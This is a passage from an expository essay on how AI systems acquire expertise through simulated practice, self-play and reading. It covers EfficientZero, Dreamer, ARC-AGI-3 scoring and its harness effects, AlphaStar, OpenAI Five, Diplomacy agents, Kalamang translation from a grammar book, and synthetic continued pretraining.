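The Atari 100k test allows a program only 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play at four frames per decision. The human testers also had two hours to get used to each game, although they brought a lifetime of other experience.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that MuZero reached a median of only 23% of the human score under this limit. They built EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with three changes to how it learns from limited experience.

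The most important change gave the simulator more feedback. MuZero's simulator learns only from rewards, values and action choices, and in many games the reward is usually zero. EfficientZero also encodes the screen that actually appeared next and trains the simulator's predicted hidden state to match that encoding, so each real step provides hundreds of numbers as feedback.

EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps, because the exact moment of a reward is hard to predict. If a Pong player leaves the paddle still as the ball approaches, for example, anyone can see that the player will miss, but it is hard to tell on which frame the opponent will score. Finally, old recordings reflect the weaker play of an earlier version of the program, so EfficientZero uses a shorter stretch of the oldest recordings and estimates what followed with a new search in its current simulator.

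With all three changes, EfficientZero reached a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% of the human score. DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, had reached a median of 96% with 500 times as much play. When Ye and colleagues removed the extra feedback to the simulator, EfficientZero's median fell to 34%.

Results varied widely between games. EfficientZero beat the human testers in 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it scored 414 against a human score of 30.5, and that game accounts for more than a quarter of its mean score. In Private Eye it scored 97 against a human score of 69,571, barely better than random play. Two hours of unskilled play in such a game probably include almost no successes to learn from, and a simulator can't supply knowledge of events the program has never seen.

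The two-hour figure also excludes the program's simulated experience. EfficientZero ran 50 simulations to choose each of its 100,000 actions, or about five million simulated steps in total, and it ran many more when it went back over old recordings.

### Dreamer: practising inside the model

MuZero and EfficientZero use their simulators mainly to look ahead before each move, while the Dreamer programs practice in theirs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3, which consists of three networks that learn at the same time. The world model predicts what will happen after an action, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor chooses actions.

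DreamerV3 plays the real game for a while and records what it sees. It trains the world model on these recordings, then starts from recorded situations and has the actor play 15 steps inside the model. The critic scores each imagined sequence, and the actor learns to make the better choices more often. Back in the real game, the actor picks its moves directly, without search.

DreamerV3's hidden state, unlike MuZero's, has to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Hafner and colleagues found that the program's performance depended mainly on this reconstruction signal and much less on rewards. This means a system can learn a lot about how a world works before it succeeds at anything there.

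The program handled more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari games, with the same settings. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, where players explore a randomly generated landscape of blocks, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better pickaxe, smelt iron for an even better one, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Earlier programs needed recordings of human play or a series of lessons that researchers designed.

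Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of DreamerV3 without either. Every copy found at least one diamond during its 100 million steps of training, but at the end of training only 0.4% of the 30-minute games produced one. The researchers also helped the program by rewarding it for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, making blocks easier to break, and letting it craft tools with a single command instead of moving items with a mouse.

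At 20 steps per second, 100 million steps come to about 58 days of play, although the 2023 paper gives a figure of about 100 days of in-game time. Each copy trained for about nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 games running at once. DreamerV3 trained on 32 replayed steps for every new one, and each replayed step could start an imagined sequence of 15 steps. That gives about 48 billion imagined steps, or 76 years of play. This is nearly 500 times as much as the program's real play, but it still needed the 58 days of real play first.

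### Learning Minecraft from recordings

The argument for rapid expertise assumes that a system can start from material people have already produced. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested something close to this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid players, including every key press and mouse movement, and did not let it interact with the game until training was over.

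Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside its own model, starting from situations in the recordings and using its own estimate of success as the reward.

Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real games of up to 60 minutes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. An agent that the researchers built from Google's Gemma 3 model and trained only to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the learned simulator improved on imitation, especially for the hardest items. The 0.7% is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per game, used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and received prompts for the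 intermediate tasks in order.

In a separate test of Dreamer 4's simulator, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best rival simulator. But the simulator keeps only 9.6 seconds of history, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Its developers describe it as far from a full copy of the game.

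The internet has a great deal of gameplay video but hardly any records of which buttons the players pressed. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4's simulator on 2,541 hours of video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the simulator predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with all 2,541. When the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscape, it still predicted their effects fairly well in two other regions with very different scenery. It needed video of those regions, however, and a version trained only on video of the ordinary landscape generated poor images of the Nether, the game's fiery underworld.

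The table separates experience that came from a real game from experience that each system generated.

| System and game | Real experience | Imagined experience |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, one Atari game | 20 billion frames (about 10.5 years) | 50 simulations per move |
| EfficientZero, one Atari game | 400,000 frames (about 2 hours) | More than 5 million steps |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | 100 million steps (about 58 days) | About 48 billion steps (76 years) |
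| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | 2,541 hours of other people's play (about 106 days) | All of its own trial and error |

### Generated worlds

Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of video from one game. A more general simulator might generate a world for whatever an agent needed to practise. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a wide range of real video and games, generates varied scenes that a user can explore. The company has also built SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions and pursues goals in 3D virtual worlds.

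*SIMA 2* (2025) reports that its agent could act in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, which were unlike the games it knew, and that it improved there using only experience it had generated itself. This is close to what the argument for rapid expertise describes, since machines produced both the world and the practice. However, improving inside a generated world shows only that the agent can learn that world. If objects there fall or break in the wrong way, the agent will learn the wrong lesson, and more practice in the same world will not correct it. The paper calls its results a promising path towards robots and other physical agents, but this is a hope that the skills will transfer, not a measured result.

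Genie 3 may not be accurate enough for most skills. According to Hafner and colleagues, models of its kind still have trouble simulating the precise physics of object interactions and often need many processors to run one scene. They could not test Genie 3 on the 16 Minecraft tasks because its user can only move the camera and press a single all-purpose "interact" button. SIMA 2's limits include a short memory and difficulty with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning.

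### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

MuZero, EfficientZero and DreamerV3 start every game with no prior knowledge. People who pick up a new game already know that objects persist, that walls block movement and that a moving figure may be chasing them, so they often make progress within minutes. Large AI models also have a lot of prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of whether they can use it to learn something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, as part of a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019.

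*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At each turn, the player sees the grid and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

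Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier with new elements. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so that knowledge from books would not help much. Automated tests with up to a million random moves checked that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. People can solve all the games, most of them in a few minutes.

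The designers also tried to make each game new. In one test, they checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

### How the scoring works

The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a system gets full credit for a level if it matches the human count, up to 115% if it needs fewer actions, and nothing if it doesn't finish. Extra actions reduce the credit quadratically, according to *Schema* (2026). If people need 20 actions and the system needs 40, it gets (20/40)², or 25%. If it needs 200, it gets 1%.

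Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. In a game with six levels weighted from 1 to 6, a system that finishes only the first three can score at most 6/21, or about 29%, however efficiently it plays. The final score is the average over all games.

RHAE measures speed by the number of actions a system takes in the real game. Thinking, using tools and trying out ideas internally don't count as actions, so a system could calculate for hours between moves without lowering its score. It could also write a program that imitates the game and test its plans there without penalty. This makes the test unusually relevant to the argument for rapid expertise, though its scores show little about how much time or computation a system used.

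The human standard is modest because it comes from people on their first attempt, in sessions of about 20 minutes at most. A perfect score means a system learns a small game as efficiently as a newcomer. It does not show that the system could match someone who has practised a profession for ten years.

### The rise in scores

The ARC Prize Foundation's April 2026 revision of its ARC-AGI-3 paper gave the best score at the benchmark's release as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the software around the model.

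A system that finished every level and always needed the same multiple of the human action count would score 0.50% if it took about 14 times as many actions as a person, 30.16% if it took about 1.8 times as many, and 62.7% if it took about 1.26 times as many. These multiples are only a guide, because actual results mix unfinished levels with efficient ones. Even so, AI systems went from near-total failure to nearly human efficiency in about six months.

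A harness is the software around a model. A language model only turns an input into an output, and the harness determines what that input contains. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists what a harness can control in ARC-AGI-3, including the model's memory, its tools, how it organises its planning, and whether it chooses one action at a time or a whole sequence.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which favors no company. The foundation treats this score as the like-for-like figure. The model scored 99.9% the same day with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The two figures therefore don't show progress over time, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026).

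Context management, which means deciding what earlier material to keep in a model's limited input, plausibly matters a great deal in these games. One grid has 4,096 cells, so 200 turns produce more than 800,000 cells. If the harness drops or badly summarises the early turns, the model may reach the later levels without the rules it discovered earlier. Those levels depend on the rules and count for most of the score.

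This suggests that GPT-6 Astra could already work out most of the rules, and that the Standard harness lost some of what the model had learned. The Next Web's headline goes a little too far, because managing the context isn't enough to discover how a game works. But OpenAI can't credit the whole 99.9% to the model either. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, while 99.9% is more informative about what a complete system can do, provided that OpenAI's features are equally useful for tasks unlike ARC-AGI-3.

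Trouble reading pictures, as well as trouble learning rules, may also explain part of the AI systems' low scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of grids. On these, people no longer needed fewer steps than the AI system. The experiment was small, and the text versions could not match the originals exactly because some of the puzzles' logic is spatial.

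### Could developers prepare for the test?

A game is unfamiliar to a system only if the system has not trained on many similar games. Developers had plenty of opportunity to learn the format of ARC-AGI-3. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview that the foundation ran in 2025 with six games, three of them public. The full version includes 25 public games.

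The preview also shows why the foundation cares so much about efficiency. It allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game and used the number of actions only to break ties between systems that had completed the same number of levels. A program could therefore make a lot of progress by trying almost everything. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning with an image-processing network and scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). This score can't be compared with the later ones because the games and scoring were different.

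The foundation thinks developers had already weakened its two earlier tests, deliberately or not, through the way they trained their models. Those tests used static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. With enough puzzles, hardly anything in the test is new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used the correct colours.

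The same approach could work for ARC-AGI-3. The games are computer programs with a clear test for success, so a developer could generate large numbers of them and train a model to explore and infer rules. The foundation's main defence is to keep most of the games secret. It holds 55 semi-private games for its own evaluations, which produced the official scores, and another 55 for its competition. Secrecy stops developers from training on these games but not on similar ones. It also limits most outside researchers to the 25 public games, which are the easiest to prepare for.

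If a system had practised on thousands of invented games and could then learn a new one in a few dozen moves, its score would still reflect a useful general skill. People also learn new games faster after playing many others. But the system would have acquired that skill through extensive training in a closely related area, so its score would be weaker evidence of how it would do in a field where nobody had prepared it.

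OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation that released the test is more cautious and says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and a set of small games covers only a tiny part of that. When it released the test, the foundation argued that AI reasoning works well only in fields where the underlying model has enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether it is right. It added that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. That contrast seems overstated, since human experts also rely heavily on detailed knowledge and good feedback.

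GPT-6 Astra's results count against the foundation's claim if the games were unfamiliar to the model, but fit the claim well if OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games. The scores alone don't show which was the case. A new kind of test would do better, but it would fairly test how a model handles unfamiliar tasks only until developers had seen the format.

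## StarCraft, Dota 2 and Diplomacy: games with hidden information and many players

In Atari games and Minecraft, programs had to discover the rules. For StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, developers can let a program practise in the actual game, so the simulator is as exact as in Go, and the difficulty comes from the other players. In StarCraft and Dota, each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units and has to guess what the enemy is preparing. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for the same territory, and none can take much of it without help from some of the others.

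A program can still practise against copies of itself, but it learns to deal with players that behave as it does. Whether this also prepares it to play with people depends on the game.

### AlphaStar and its league of opponents

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually for two players. Each player gathers resources, builds an army from one of three "races" with different units, and scouts to see what the other is building. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game.

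At each step AlphaStar chooses among about 10^26 possible actions, and it takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won, so exploring at random doesn't work well. For example, if a program has learned to fight with ground units, its first attempts to use aircraft will be clumsy and lose games. Training will then steer it away from aircraft long before it can use them properly.

DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to predict human players' actions in recordings of 971,000 games by the top 22% of players. At about ten minutes per game, that is roughly 18 years of play. Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked players.

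It then improved through reinforcement learning, in games against other versions of itself. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains with rock-paper-scissors. If a program mostly plays rock, its next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the next goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program isn't getting any better. Types of army in StarCraft beat one another in similar cycles.

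To break these cycles, DeepMind trained twelve agents together in a "league" and saved almost 900 copies of them. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat the whole league. Three "main exploiters" trained to beat only the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The exploiters played much the same role as the adversaries that later beat KataGo, but during training, when the main agents could still learn from losing.

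The main agents played half of their games against past members of the league, mostly the ones they found hardest to beat. Each opponent was weighted by (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. For example, if p is 2 and an agent has a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of beating three opponents, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent would then meet the hardest opponent in 71% of these games and the easiest in about 1%.

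Training lasted 44 days. For each agent, the system processed about 50,000 decisions per second, each covering 0.37 seconds of play on average. That comes to about 2,200 years of play per agent, or half that if the 50,000 includes second uses of the same recordings.

During training, the part of AlphaStar that estimates who is winning could also use information from the opponent's side, which the simulator provides but a real match does not. In a separate test, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. The finished program did not need the extra information, because AlphaStar uses the estimate only for learning.

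The final version played anonymously on the game's official server. It reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. But it played only 30 rated games with each race, and its opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they had no chance to find a winning trick and repeat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how vulnerable the system was to such tricks.

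They also measured how much the human games contributed, using a smaller training setup with one map and one race. The ratings below are on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores zero.

| How AlphaStar used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
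| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar scored below StarCraft's easiest built-in bot, which rated 418. A longer run might have done better, but the gap is very large. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation until DeepMind used the human games to guide it. Those games mattered throughout training because they kept AlphaStar practising strategies it would otherwise have abandoned too early.

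### OpenAI Five and the question of human data

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero" with special abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. In that time, OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, makes about 20,000 decisions for each hero.

AlphaStar needed human data to start training, but OpenAI Five did not. A widely read forum review of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate mistakenly says both needed it, and counts them as slight evidence for Hanson for that reason. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five started with random parameters and learned entirely from self-play, without human replays. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this for the finished system, with one small exception. To make practice games more varied, the training software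 sometimes changed which items a hero bought, choosing substitutes from the items people usually buy for that hero.

OpenAI Five depended on human knowledge of the game, which its developers supplied by hand. They wrote fixed rules for the order in which heroes buy items and improve their abilities, which items heroes keep ready to use, and how the courier delivers purchases. They also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and left out some items.

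The rewards also contained human knowledge, because the developers chose them at the start based on their own familiarity with the game. A win earned 5 points for each hero on the team, but the program also received smaller rewards for things players generally consider good, such as 0.006 points for each unit of gold, and it lost a point when its hero died. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing, the program learned more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a simple scripted bot and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. Nobody showed that rewarding only wins and losses would have been enough to reach that level.

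The training run took ten months, including about 180 days of training. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the program played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. A professional who plays ten hours a day for ten years accumulates a little over four years of play, so the program's experience equals more than 10,000 such careers.

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship, and two of its three games against Team Secret, a professional team. From October onwards it won all twelve of its recorded games against professional teams, ending with two against OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019. It then played 7,257 public games and won 99.4% of them, or about 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned.

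OpenAI later trained a new copy, called Rerun, using the final settings from the start. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original's computation, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original. Much of the original ten months had therefore gone into working out how to train the program and keeping up with changes to the game. People can easily leave out this human work when they report how quickly a machine learned a field.

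### Why copies are enough in a two-sided contest

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Let u(p, q) be the first player's average result when the players use strategies p and q. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in any such game with finitely many strategies,

max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q) = v.

The left side is the best result the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows the strategy and gives the best possible reply. The middle expression is the lowest result the opponent can hold the first player to. Because the two are equal, the first player has a strategy p* that earns at least v on average against anybody. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 and p* picks each option at random with probability 1/3. Any opponent facing p*, whether a world champion or someone who always plays rock, can expect to win,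 lose and draw equally often.

A pair of such strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If self-play reaches an equilibrium and the game favours neither side, the program cannot lose on average to people it has never played, whatever their habits. Vinyals and colleagues note that self-play converges to an equilibrium in these games if each new version trains against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. Two laboratories could find different equilibrium strategies, and neither program would have an advantage over the other.

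The guarantee applies to the idealised strategy, and KataGo's defeats show that a real program can fall far short of it. An equilibrium strategy also doesn't take full advantage of weak opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, p* only breaks even on average, while paper would win every time.

Dota 2 has ten players, but it is close to a two-player game because copies of one network control all five heroes on a team. The developers used a "team spirit" setting, τ, to share rewards among the heroes. A hero with an individual reward of ρ receives (1 − τ)ρ plus τ times the team's average. If one hero earns 10 points and the others earn nothing, then with τ at 0.3 that hero gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6. The developers raised τ to 1 during training, so that all five heroes received the same reward. Berner and colleagues guess that their methods can solve "any zero-sum two-team continuous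 environment" that computers can simulate in enough parallel copies. This is a bold claim, but it doesn't cover most of what people do together, which isn't a zero-sum contest between two teams.

When a game has more than two players, or when their interests partly agree, no strategy comes with such a guarantee. Two players can combine against a third who has made no mistake. A game may also have several equilibria, and if players follow different ones, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Self-play can still succeed in these games. In 2019 Pluribus, a program that learned from self-play, beat professionals at six-player poker, but this was an experimental result that the theory did not guarantee.

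### Learning to drive on the wrong side

A simple case shows how perfect practice can fail. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to their own left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each gets 1 point. Otherwise, they crash and each gets −10.

Let q be the share of drivers who keep right. Keeping right then earns q − 10(1 − q) on average, or 11q − 10, and keeping left earns 1 − 11q. The two are equal when q is one half. Above that, keeping right is better, so more drivers learn to do it and q rises to 1. Below one half, q falls to 0.

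Now suppose that two populations of programs learn to drive separately, each by practising with its own members. Chance differences early in training lead one population to drive on the left and the other on the right. Every driver in both populations earns the maximum of 1 point, so further training can't improve their scores. But if a driver from the left-hand population joins the right-hand one, it crashes into everyone it meets.

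This driver's simulator gave the correct result for every pair of choices, and the driver had learned the best response to everyone it practised with. But the simulator lacked one fact about other people. No amount of practice at home would reveal that fact, although watching a single car in the new country probably would.

Conventions do not always cause trouble. OpenAI Five had practised only with copies of itself as teammates, yet OpenAI found that it could also play on mixed teams with people, who reported feeling supported. Its developers had assumed that it would need special training for this. The evidence is informal, though, and gives little idea of how much weaker a mixed team was than a team of copies. Varied practice may have helped. An early one-against-one version beat other bots but "got confused against humans", and began to beat people after OpenAI varied the health, speed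 and other properties of the units during training.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players each control a great power, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually succeeds only if another unit supports it, and that unit often belongs to a different player. Players spend most of the game negotiating in private, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In "no-press" Diplomacy they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

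In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Meta tested self-play on a two-player version and the full seven-player no-press game. Their agent, DORA, used no human games. It became superhuman in the two-player version, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA did poorly against six agents that had first learned from human games, but one of those agents also did poorly against six copies of DORA. If DORA had simply been weak, that agent should have done well, so the two groups had probably learned different conventions, like the two populations of drivers.

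Self-play was enough with two players but apparently not with seven. This comparison is especially useful because the same team used closely related methods in both versions, and the rules were nearly the same.

The team's next approach kept the agent close to human play while it looked for better moves. Suppose that τ(a) is now the probability that a person would choose move a, according to a model trained on human games, and Q(a) is the move's estimated value. The agent chooses its own probabilities π to maximise

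Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's choice, and the second measures how far that choice departs from human habits. The solution makes π(a) proportional to τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, while the agent estimates that attacking is worth 0.1 more. The agent then attacks about 11% of the time when λ is 1, 23% when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. As λ shrinks, the agent goes from imitating people closely to following its own calculations. The same formula can predict the other players' moves, since they presumably also look for good moves without giving up all their habits.

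*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined this penalty with self-play in an agent called Diplodocus. Two versions of it entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games.

Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the full game with negotiation. Meta trained it on an online archive that included more than 40,000 human games with messages. Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation, then planned its own moves with the same kind of penalty. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed those that looked nonsensical or unwise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that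 Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The league was anonymous and its short turns limited how much players could negotiate, so the result doesn't show that Cicero would do as well in long bargaining between people who know each other.

### Conventions as content

These games suggest that published material and simulation supply different parts of what an expert needs to know. By playing with copies of itself, a system can learn what follows from a move and find strategies that people missed. It cannot learn this way which of several workable conventions a particular group of people has adopted, because the game's rules do not determine that. It has to learn the convention from records of people or from dealing with them. A language model could stand in for the other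 people, as some researchers have used models to stand in for survey respondents, but what the model learned about people also came from human records.

AlphaStar needed human games for a different reason. Two-player StarCraft is zero-sum, so self-play could in principle have found strong strategies on its own, but the search was too hard without examples of sensible play. More computation or better exploration methods might remove the need for human data in StarCraft, but not in a game like Diplomacy, where a program can practise perfectly against itself and still learn to play in ways that don't work with humans.

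For skills learned in simulation to work in the real domain, the simulation needs realistic players as well as accurate rules. DORA practised in an exact copy of Diplomacy, but its skill did not fully transfer because the players it later met were unlike its practice partners. Negotiation, management and much of law also depend on how other people behave, and they lack exact rules. However, where good records exist, an AI system may quickly learn how people behave. Diplodocus and Cicero learned the habits of human players from archives, and neither needed years of its own games with people.

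## A rare language and other specialist texts: expertise from reading

Diplodocus and Cicero combined archives of human games with practice in the actual game. Researchers can't easily test how much of a field a language model can learn from reading alone, because the model has usually read the field's literature already. They need a well-documented subject that hardly appears in the model's training data, such as a rare language.

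### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is an Indonesian language with very few speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues turned a 500-page grammar of Kalamang and a dictionary with over 3,000 definitions into a test called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). According to *Cartridges* (2025), the test supplies the grammar, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. A model receives some or all of this in its prompt and then translates new sentences in either direction. Its weights don't change, so anything it learns about Kalamang comes from the prompt.

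A person who did not know Kalamang studied the same material, took the same test, and did better than the first models Tanzer and colleagues tried. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take the whole grammar in one prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person did.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) identifies several weaknesses in these comparisons. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy. The person may have learned some of the language from the test sentences. Google also had the person, who was not fluent, rate both their own translations and the model's. The Kalamang grammar was written for linguists, so it is a poor textbook for any learner.

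Later models did better with the same material. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 17 out of 100 on Kalamang without material, 45 with the grammar, 57 with the example sentences and 58 with both. The paper's main test used another language and harder sentences from a specific field. With example sentences, the model translated about as well as a linguist, but native speakers rarely found its translations as fluent as a native speaker's.

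### Examples and explanations

A grammar book contains explanations, such as where the verb goes, and examples, which are sentences in the language with translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the two to find out which the models were using. The examples and word pairs came to about 18,000 tokens and the explanations to about 81,000. The researchers gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model, and scored its translations with chrF++, which measures overlap in letters and words with a correct translation, from 0 to 100.

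| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, a separate word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's sentence pairs, the same word list and 400 more pairs, without explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

Removing the explanations from the book lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by less than four points and did not lower the score for translation into English. Removing the examples lowered the scores by about twelve points into Kalamang and seven into English.

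The explanations alone still roughly doubled the score that the model got with no material, but the gain may have come from the many Kalamang words they mention rather than from an understanding of grammar. Aycock and colleagues found that the score depended closely on how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt, which was enough to explain the small advantage of the whole book over its examples alone. They also trained a small translation model on the book's sentence pairs, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, although it did worse into English.

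The models could make some use of grammar in other tasks. Gemini was best at telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one when the book's explanations were replaced with a systematic list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, and the book's examples were kept. Even then, the gain over examples alone was at most three percentage points.

GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern as Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model. Adding the grammar to the example sentences raised GPT-4.1's score by less than the margin of error. A stronger model might still learn more from explanations. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested this skill with invented languages, for which a prompt can include the complete grammar. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences got longer. The most common errors were recalling the wrong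 word, making one up and leaving a word untranslated.

Training may be able to fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) treats using an unfamiliar grammar as a general skill and trains models in it by reinforcement learning. The aim is for them to apply the skill to languages they have never seen. A developer could prepare a model for MTOB this way without teaching it any Kalamang, much as practice on invented games might prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3.

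The Kalamang results are encouraging but narrow evidence that an AI system can become an expert quickly. A model with no knowledge of a language can produce rough translations in the time it takes to process a prompt, which no person can do. But it has done so mainly by matching new sentences to similar, already translated ones. This method would probably work less well in a field that publishes its principles but few worked examples.

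### Turning a few documents into many

A prompt can also hold only a limited amount of text. MTOB's word list, sentence pairs and longer grammar extract are together too long for Meta's Llama 3 models, and the literature of a profession is far longer. The alternative is to train the model on the documents, so that their content ends up in its weights.

Simply training a language model on specialist texts works badly. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model has to see a fact hundreds or thousands of times, in varied wording, before it learns it. A model that has read "A is B" may still fail to answer when asked what B is. Popular subjects such as linear algebra cause little trouble because the internet has countless lecture notes, forum answers and programs about them, but a specialist document may state each fact only once.

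Yang and colleagues' solution is to have a language model write the missing variety. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, meaning the people, places, objects and concepts in it. For a textbook on linear algebra, the list might include "vector", "linear space" and "singular value decomposition".
2. The program picks two or three entities from the list, gives them to the model together with the document, and asks it to explain how they are related in that document. It repeats this for a large number of pairs and triplets.
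3. A second model trains on all the resulting passages in the usual way, by predicting each next token. Some general text goes into the mix so that the model doesn't forget what it knew.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entities. Thirty entities make 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so a short article can yield thousands of different passages.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, a 350-fold increase. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, on this text and gave it 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the originals. The model could not look at the documents during the test.

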